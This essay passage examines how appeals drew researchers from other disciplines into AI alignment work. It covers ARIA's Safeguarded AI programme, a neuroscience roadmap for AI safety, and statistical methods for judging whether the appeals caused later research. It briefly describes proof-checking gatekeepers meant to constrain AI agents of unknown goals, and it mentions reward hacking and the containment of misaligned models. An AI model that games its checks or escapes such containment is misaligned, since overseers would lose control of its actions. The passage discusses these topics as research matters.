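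Students also face a penalty for changing speciality. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), doctoral applicants who were changing were less likely to be admitted, and those who changed were less likely to graduate. The average change lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 to 1.09 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured the distance between specialities. A drop of that size matters much more at a programme that admits one in twenty applicants than at one that admits half.

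### How a method spread through cancer research

Scientists sometimes change direction in large numbers. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura explains how researchers from many specialities came to study cancer through genes. Before the mid-1970s the field included immunologists, biochemists and specialists in hormones and viruses, and molecular biologists had only a small part in it. By 1984 researchers were joining the molecular biologists mainly because so many others had.

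Fujimura's explanation is that the molecular biologists offered "doable" problems. A problem is doable if scientists can investigate it with available techniques, their laboratory has or can easily get the staff and equipment, and the result will satisfy an audience such as a funder. Working on a question that fails any of these conditions is bad for a scientist's career, even if the question is fascinating.

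The problems came with what Fujimura calls a standardised package, a theory combined with the tools for testing it. The theory was that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The tools were methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA. At first only specialists could use them, but by the early 1980s a laboratory could buy manuals of step-by-step recipes and order enzymes by post. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for reading DNA sequences, gave a student with no sequencing experience a gene to sequence. Within seven months the student had correctly read about 1,000 letters of DNA.

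Supporters of the theory also gave away their tools. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes, pieces of DNA used to find a matching gene, that a technician worked full time making and mailing them.

The National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects in 1983, worth $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, worth $103.2 million. It created the category only in 1983, so part of this growth may have come from scientists applying a fashionable word to work they were already doing. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold in the ten years to 1987, which suggests much of the growth was real.

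Many of these researchers learned new methods instead of keeping their own, which was practical because other people had already made the new methods reliable and easy to use. An appeal's success therefore depends mainly on how easily people can get from what they can already do to a problem worth solving. A familiar method makes this easier, and so does a good package. The Trojan Detection Challenge offered such a package, with networks to download and existing detectors to improve on. The 2019 call for social scientists suited their methods well but didn't provide a set of questions ready for debate.

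The cancer researchers also wanted what the package offered. Virologists who studied tumours had faced criticism because their work had done little for human patients, and oncogenes gave them a way to respond to that criticism. Vael Gates, by contrast, could have run experiments on debate but didn't find the work attractive.

### Proofs in place of tests

Formal verification is a good test of whether familiar methods help, because its researchers already prove that systems are safe. They write an exact specification of what a system should do, then prove mathematically that the system meets it. In a DARPA programme, verified software running on real machines, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

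In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, began a programme to extend this approach to AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the reasoning. Like MIRI's 2014 agenda, it begins with the limits of testing: a model can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tried. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee of the form

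P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every starting condition C in a set I.

The set I can be infinite, so no amount of testing could establish this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with others, names three things that such a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the AI system's effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the process would go roughly like this:

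1. Engineers and AI assistants build a model of the grid, including what they don't know about weather, demand and equipment failures. Teams of people audit it.
2. They write a specification. One of Dalrymple's examples sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the grid controller meets the specification, and writes the proof down as a certificate.
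4. A simple program, which people have verified separately, checks the certificate. The operator uses the controller only if the certificate passes.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that finds the proof, because a false proof would fail the last step. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. He hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

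The first two steps are the weak point. A valid proof about a modelled grid may guarantee nothing about the real grid if the two differ. Engineers can write a specification for a grid because they know what a blackout is. Writing one for a general assistant is much harder because nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a violation, which also limits the comparison with computer security.

Dalrymple divided the work according to three objections he expected: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much, and that nobody would use the result. The programme now has £59 million, and few of the theorists it funds needed to learn a new method. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams include specialists in logic, probability and category theory (the mathematical study of how structures fit together)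 from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa. Vanessa Kosoy received funding for the learning theory of safe agents. David Corfield, the philosopher who had questioned logical induction in 2016, also received funding.

### What changed after launch

The programme's aims have changed a lot since then. ARIA (2025) set a deadline of 1 October for teams competing to do the machine learning work, which would have run from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary skills.

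ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. One team in the first round had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that existing projects will run to their planned end but new money will go mainly to cybersecurity. The original plan relied on the hope that companies would keep dangerous AI off the open market, but ARIA concluded that this hope had proved false. If anyone can get a powerful model, a gatekeeper around one company's model protects people less than software that is hard to attack.

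Nora Ammann, who had founded the fellowship organisation Principles of Intelligence, took over as director and rewrote the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write verified software. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it had seemed, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA first put the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI", but ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", beside work on checking where physical objects come from.

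The researchers kept their methods through all these changes and can still publish in their own field. But the programme can now succeed by proving that a firewall is secure, which is far from showing that a powerful AI system will do what people intend.

### An appeal to neuroscientists

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) made an even broader offer to neuroscientists. Its 15 co-authors include researchers at Stanford, Yale and the Allen Institute, and it addresses both neuroscientists who might contribute and AI safety funders who might pay them. It starts from the observation that people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and understand what others mean by an ambiguous request. The brain already gives people these abilities, which engineers want in AI.

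Mineault and colleagues assessed eight proposals. Some were to simulate a brain, either by training a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour or by copying a brain's wiring in detail. Others were to give AI particular properties of brains. For example, researchers could train an image classifier partly on brain recordings, in the hope that changes too small for a person to notice would no longer fool it. They could also try to work out what the brain is optimising and give AI systems similar goals. The last was to study neural networks with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

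For each proposal, they asked which risk it addressed and what data and equipment it would need. They preferred approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. They said that many of the ideas were still early and that a detailed simulation of a whole brain was probably many years away.

An obvious objection is that human brains are not very safe. People fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues agree, and recommend copying only useful properties such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. This requires knowing which parts of the brain produce cooperation, which produce cruelty, and whether the two can be separated. Finding this out may be no easier than working on the AI system directly.

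The idea had supporters before the roadmap. The programme of Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included a talk on brain wiring and AI safety by Andrew Payne, who became a co-author of the roadmap, and one on brain emulation by Patrick Mineault, its lead author. According to Mineault's summary *NeuroAI for AI safety*, the roadmap came from the Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on neuroscience and longevity. So people who already wanted more brain research were arguing for it on safety grounds. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what followed.

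Some funding for this work is available through Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, which accepts applications all year and reviews them every quarter. The wider field that combines neuroscience and AI is also active but has mostly pursued other goals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025, names three weaknesses of current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, it learns in ways that make it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. Only brittleness is close to the safety problems in the roadmap. Mineault and another co-author, Andreas Tolias, were among the announced speakers for *Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro*, a workshop at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but its theme was intelligence that combines several senses. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*, an account of a National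 Institutes of Health workshop, anticipates a predictive model of the human brain.

### Contribution or relabelling?

The easier it is for researchers to keep their methods, the easier it is for them to keep everything else as well. A laboratory that maps brains can write "AI safety" on a grant application and go on mapping brains. This may be quite sincere, since people tend to believe that their own subject is important. Four signs suggest that researchers are making a real contribution:

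1. Alignment changed a decision about the work, such as which system they study or what they assume about it.
2. They can describe a result that would please their own discipline but count as a failure for alignment.
3. People outside the discipline use what they produce.
4. They work on something that makes alignment difficult, and don't assume that someone else will solve it.

| Sign | Safeguarded AI | Neuroscience |
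|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | Clear in the original plan, uncertain for some theory projects | Clear for work on neural networks, doubtful for brain maps |
| Possible failure | Clear | Clear for robustness, vague for simulation |
| Outside use | Too early to judge | Some, in interpretability, before the roadmap |
| Difficult part | Central in 2024, less so in 2026 | Depends on knowing which human traits to copy |

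The theory projects are the hardest part of Safeguarded AI to judge. Of the first 18 on ARIA's list, 11 have titles, such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", that mention neither AI nor machine learning. That is only weak evidence that teams relabelled old projects, because Dalrymple had asked for a very general language for describing uncertain systems. ARIA also required the teams to produce a single joint definition of that language, about as long as a dissertation, which made it harder to pass off an old project as new because each team's work had to fit with the others'.

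The fourth sign shows the largest change. The gatekeeper was supposed to limit what an AI agent could do even if nobody knew the agent's goals. In the revised programme, AI agents do much of the work, and Ammann writes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme therefore now relies partly on its agents being aligned. The programme may still help with reward hacking, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to game than a set of tests. For this reason, Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models with the toolkit.

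Among the neuroscience proposals, training on brain data does well on the second sign. Researchers can take two similar models, train one of them on brain recordings, and try to fool both. If the model trained on recordings is no harder to fool, the method has failed as safety research, however well that model predicts the activity of neurons. Brain simulation has no test like this yet, and a complete simulation of a mouse brain would be a major achievement for neuroscience whether or not it made any AI system safer.

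The roadmap's most convincing example is interpretability, where methods inspired by neuroscience were already in use. Adam Shai took this route from neuroscience to language models, and Elliott Thornley took a similar one from philosophy to the shutdown problem. Both kept much of their training but applied it to a new subject. This is probably the best thing for an appeal to ask for, because newcomers can do competent work early while the alignment problem still determines what they work on.

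### Do AI assistants make it easier to change fields?

If an AI assistant can supply the skills a newcomer lacks, keeping familiar methods should matter less. The research behind the pivot penalty largely predates such assistants, so the penalty may have shrunk since. No one seems to have measured this directly in 2026.

Formal verification provides the best indirect evidence. Proofs about software have always taken much more work as programs grow, which limited the method to specialists. Ammann expects AI to change this, and ARIA's 2026 call for projects asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could now verify. Ammann also cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, a job that would have taken an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. These are signs that a mathematician or a lawyer with an idea for an experiment may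 no longer need to hire a programmer.

But the model in that test was rebuilding an existing program, so it had an exact target. Newcomers to alignment seldom have one. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will need to focus on the specifications and assumptions behind them, because a mistake there would undermine everything that follows. An assistant may help a newcomer write a specification, but the newcomer has to understand the problem well enough to notice when the specification is wrong, and that understanding takes longer to learn than any other part of a new field.

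Better AI assistants can also make a newcomer's skills less valuable. ARIA had intended the £18 million for researchers who would adapt AI models to the programme's methods, but moved it to the toolkit because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. If specialists join alignment because their method fits, an AI system could learn that method while they are still learning about the problem.

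## Did the appeals cause the work or follow trends already under way?

Familiar methods, grants and benchmarks make an appeal easier to answer, but researchers might have taken up the same work without the appeal. An appeal's effect is the difference between the work that followed it and the work that would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the latter, so it has to be estimated, usually from a similar discipline that received no appeal.

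### A worked example

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone publishes an appeal to discipline A in 2016 and nobody appeals to discipline B.

| Alignment papers per year (invented) | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline A, appeal in 2016 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Discipline B, no appeal | 20 | 30 | 60 |

After the appeal, A's output rose by 60 papers a year and B's by 30. The estimated effect is

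(120 − 60) − (60 − 30) = 30 papers a year.

This is right only if A and B would have grown by the same amount without the appeal. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers call this the parallel trends assumption and often check it by looking at earlier years. The check fails here because A grew by 40 papers between 2012 and 2016 and B by only 10, so A was already gaining 30 papers on B every four years. If that had continued, A would have reached 120 papers in 2020 without the appeal, and the appeal would have had no effect.

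The choice of scale also matters. Both disciplines doubled their output after 2016, so comparing percentages shows no effect, even without the 2012 figures. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) points out that researchers often have no theoretical basis for choosing a scale. This is a problem for studying alignment, because some disciplines started with hundreds of papers and others with almost none.

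Matching trends before an appeal wouldn't show that the appeal caused the later work either. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13, when boys have bar mitzvahs, and then diverge, although bar mitzvahs don't make boys taller. The comparison assumes that the trends would have stayed parallel without the appeal. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that this kind of assumption can't be tested directly because it concerns something that never happened. With little data, a check of earlier years can also miss a real difference in trends. In a simple case, a steady difference that the check would catch only half the time also produces a false effect half the time, compared with the usual error rate of 5 percent.

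Appeals about alignment violate other assumptions of the method. One is that nothing changes in anticipation of the appeal, but on 21 June 2016, the day *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, OpenAI reported that people were already building some of the paper's problems into Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning. Another is that the appeal doesn't affect the comparison discipline, but anyone could read the paper. Finally, there is only one discipline of machine learning, so the usual statistics can't be used to estimate how easily chance could have produced the result.

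### What was growing before 2016

Research on fooling machine learning systems goes back to at least 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to an email could get spam past a filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lists a 2007 workshop on the subject at the conference now called NeurIPS, and another workshop series that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Interest surged after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an image classifier fail. They first circulated that result in 2013, more than two years before the appeal to machine learning researchers.

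Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on such attacks had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's automatic continuation of the list had found another 2,806 by September 2026.

Toner and Acharya (2022) traced the growth of three areas of safety research in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used a map that groups papers into clusters by their citations, searched it for clusters with safety keywords, read samples of the papers, and kept eight clusters.

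| Area | Papers in its clusters | Growth | Most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Almost none before 2014, slow from about 2015, rapid from about 2017 | Two on adversarial examples, published in 2014 and 2015 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s | One from 2014 on seeing inside image classifiers |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Substantial but less sharp, with more papers in earlier years | Three from 2000 to 2009, on learning from human behaviour |

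Robustness research took off a year after the appeal, but the appeal was probably not the main cause. If it had been, the topics on its list should have grown faster than related topics it left out. Instead, security and transparency, which Amodei and colleagues had left outside their five problems, grew fastest. Reward learning, which is close to what they proposed under scalable oversight, grew less sharply.

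This comparison is rough because much of the research on reward learning was robotics with little connection to alignment. Toner and Acharya also didn't search for "distributional shift", one of the five problems, because the phrase is common throughout machine learning.

*Concrete Problems* appeared in a separate cluster on the future of AI, where it was the second most-cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. This suggests that researchers working on adversarial examples mostly cited one another, though a paper in one cluster can still influence people in another.

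Interpretability had its own sponsor in DARPA, which devised a programme on explainable AI in 2015. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe its aim as systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the programme to possible applicants on 11 August 2016, with challenge problems, an evaluation plan and a schedule. That was seven weeks after the appeal, far too soon for the programme to be a response to it.

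Privacy law may have given European researchers another motive. The European Union enacted the GDPR in 2016, and lawyers have argued since about whether it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made by machine learning. Toner and Acharya think the prospect of having to provide such explanations may have sped up European research on interpretability, a field in which the EU was a close second to the United States.

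*AI safety* (2020), a statistical study of the literature, dates a significant rise in safety research to 2015, which also puts the rise before *Concrete Problems*. But the Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, so earlier efforts to build the field may have contributed.

### Why the totals differ a hundredfold

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has the largest counts of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles came out between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312 percent over the period, with an especially big jump in 2023. A later ETO table lists 11,829 articles from American organisations from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. For the same six years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 585 safety papers at three leading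 machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

The gap exists partly because ETO searches a vast collection of English-language research, while the conferences publish only a small fraction of it. Much of the rest comes from differing definitions. ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects, and describes this definition as deliberately broad. The definition covers bias, explainability and human-machine interaction as well as alignment. The conference study put most of those topics in other categories.

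ETO's definition covers much less of the work in other disciplines. It normally excludes research agendas, so it would probably exclude several of the appeals themselves. It also excludes arguments about what fairness or ethics requires and tends to leave out public policy, so a philosopher or lawyer could work on alignment for years without adding to the total.

Few of the people ETO counts can be full-time safety researchers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022. A reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations, but even several times as many researchers could hardly have written most of ETO's articles.

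ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that all AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew much faster from a much smaller base. This faster growth does not show that the appeals caused it, because robustness research was already accelerating when the period began.

National figures are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States, 119 percent in the United Kingdom, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. Most of the appeals came from people in the United States and Britain, so growth was slowest where researchers were most likely to have read one. This doesn't rule out an effect, because a count that starts small can grow faster in percentage terms. Still, something other than the appeals must have driven much of the recent growth.

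### ChatGPT and other causes

The growth of language models is the most obvious alternative explanation for the work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts more than 130,000 English-language articles about them from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent. Problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary robot now appeared in products. Once millions of people were using these models, anyone with an account could find a jailbreak or a confidently stated falsehood and write about it.

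The growth in safety papers also followed ChatGPT's release more closely than it followed the appeals. In the conference study, safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and the following spring, roughly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, the two main lists of problems for machine learning researchers were two and seven years old. An appeal can have a delayed effect, but it would be a strange coincidence if both lists had taken effect just after ChatGPT appeared.

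Government institutes may have prolonged the surge, but they came too late to start it, since Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The effect of public concern is harder to separate from that of the technology, because the people who signed several prominent open letters about AI risk in 2023 were partly reacting to the same new models.

Commercial demand for alignment work also grew, because a company can't easily sell a chatbot that ignores instructions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude, mostly from the choice of topics, that business incentives increasingly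 shape the companies' priorities. But a company sincerely worried about misalignment might choose the same topics.

The people writing the papers have also changed. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the study could check had such a link. Most of the growth has come from outside the community that makes the appeals. But appeals are meant to reach outsiders, so very successful ones would have produced the same pattern.

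### How papers use a citation, and why people moved

Unlike totals, evidence about individual papers and researchers can help show whether an appeal caused later work. Citations are one source, although *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) points out that researchers can cite a work they haven't read just to make an argument more persuasive.

In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their papers. Respondents said that 54 percent of the references had little or no influence. The chance of a major influence, such as a change in theory or method, rose from 6.2 percent for works with one citation to 15.6 percent for works with 1,000.

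At that rate, an appeal with 1,000 citations would have had a major influence on about 156 papers. This may be too high, because an appeal is easy to cite in an opening paragraph about why AI safety matters. Some of the 156 would also come from people who already worked on safety. Even so, the figure suggests that an appeal can influence many papers without explaining most of a field's growth. The influence is sometimes plain from the work, as when Leike and colleagues built their grid games around four of the five problems from 2016.

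New terms are weaker evidence. In the conference study, 164 papers fall under "scalable oversight", a term from the 2016 paper. But the people who ran the study chose that category name, and the papers may never use it. Researchers can also adopt a fashionable term for work already under way.

People can say what brought them into the field, though they may misremember or simplify the story. One reader credited Zabel and Muehlhauser's post with a move into security, while the mathematician who opened the 2026 forum thread credited AI's success at proving theorems, not an appeal. Such accounts are probably reliable about what finally made someone act, but less reliable about whether they would have moved a year later anyway.

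An author's earlier papers would be better evidence than citations. Someone who published on adversarial examples in 2015 and again in 2017 was not drawn to the topic by the 2016 paper, even if the later article cites it, but someone who switched from video compression to side effects after 2016 might have been. Researchers could date such moves with Hill and colleagues' distance measure, then check whether people who probably saw an appeal moved more often afterward than similar people who probably didn't.

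### A judgement for each discipline

The estimates below are rough judgements of the chance that at least half of the alignment-related work in each row would have existed by 2026 without the appeals.

| Work | Chance that at least half would exist anyway | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 95% | High |
| Security engineering | 95% | High |
| Experiments on how people judge AI debates | 50% | Low |
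| Agent foundations | 10% | High |
| Other mathematics since 2023 | 65% | Low |
| Economics | 50% | Low |
| Philosophy | 35% | Moderate |
| Law | 50% | Low |

The trends that predate the appeals are strongest in machine learning and security, which also have the most commercial demand. The 2016 paper probably still affected which small experiments people ran in the first few years, and it may have made the subject more respectable. Alignment researchers did, however, largely start the research on containing misaligned models, which is a small part of the security work.

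It is hard to tell whether the appeal for social scientists led to the experiments with human judges, because the people who made it also did some of the work. Irving had helped to propose debate before he and Askell published the appeal, and OpenAI would probably have run its own 2019 experiments even without it. The idea of debate therefore seems to have mattered more than the request for social scientists. The request wasn't entirely new either. DARPA's 2016 plan included a psychological model of explanation, so some people building AI already wanted help from psychologists.

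Agent foundations is the clearest case of a field created by an appeal and the people who made it, because MIRI chose questions that few people were studying. The field is tiny, with 27 of the 2,328 papers in the conference study, although much of its work appears elsewhere. Singular learning theory existed long before Timaeus promoted it to alignment researchers. Most of the wider interest in 2026 followed AI's success at mathematics, and it is too early to say how much Tsimerman's appeals have directed that interest.

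The evidence from economics is mixed. Bergemann and Morris responded to AISI's call, but Fudenberg and Liang had turned to alignment without an AISI grant. Economists would surely have studied AI agents anyway as those agents began to buy and sell things, but it is less certain that they would have asked about alignment.

Dai's list can explain almost none of the alignment work in philosophy. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship probably caused some of the work by Thornley and his colleagues. But philosophers willing to spend seven months on AI were already interested in it, and some might have entered the field without the fellowship.

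The effect of the appeal to legal scholars is the hardest to judge. Most of their work came after O'Keefe's posts, as it would if the posts had prompted it. But AI agents capable of fraud would have attracted lawyers eventually, and the field is too young to compare with anything.

### The appeals nobody remembers

Failed appeals leave few records. If a researcher gives a talk to a sociology department and nobody follows it up, there may be nothing to find ten years later. We know Dai's list had little effect only because Dai returned to the subject six years later and admitted it.

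This makes appeals look more effective than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people made 30 appeals and 6 led to lasting work. A historian who found all 6 successes but only 2 of the failures would report that 75 percent had worked, when the true figure was 20 percent. The historian might also misjudge why appeals succeeded, for example by crediting famous authors when most of the forgotten failures had famous authors too.

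Funders add another distortion if they choose disciplines where interest is already growing, which they have reason to do because they want good applications. In the invented example, a funder that noticed discipline A's rapid growth in 2016 and offered it grants would seem to have caused growth that was coming anyway. Comparing MIRI's neglected topics with a popular field would have the opposite effect and understate what MIRI achieved.

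Choosing a comparison discipline that published equally often just before the appeal doesn't reliably separate the appeal's effect from existing trends. Roth and colleagues warn that a group matched this way may have been having an unusually good year. Its output would then fall back to its usual level, making the appeal look more effective than it was.

The Alignment Project could provide a fairer test, because AISI appealed to many disciplines at once, before anyone knew which would respond. If AISI broke down its 800 applications by discipline, researchers could compare how many came from each discipline, including those that hardly responded, with how much that discipline had already published on AI.
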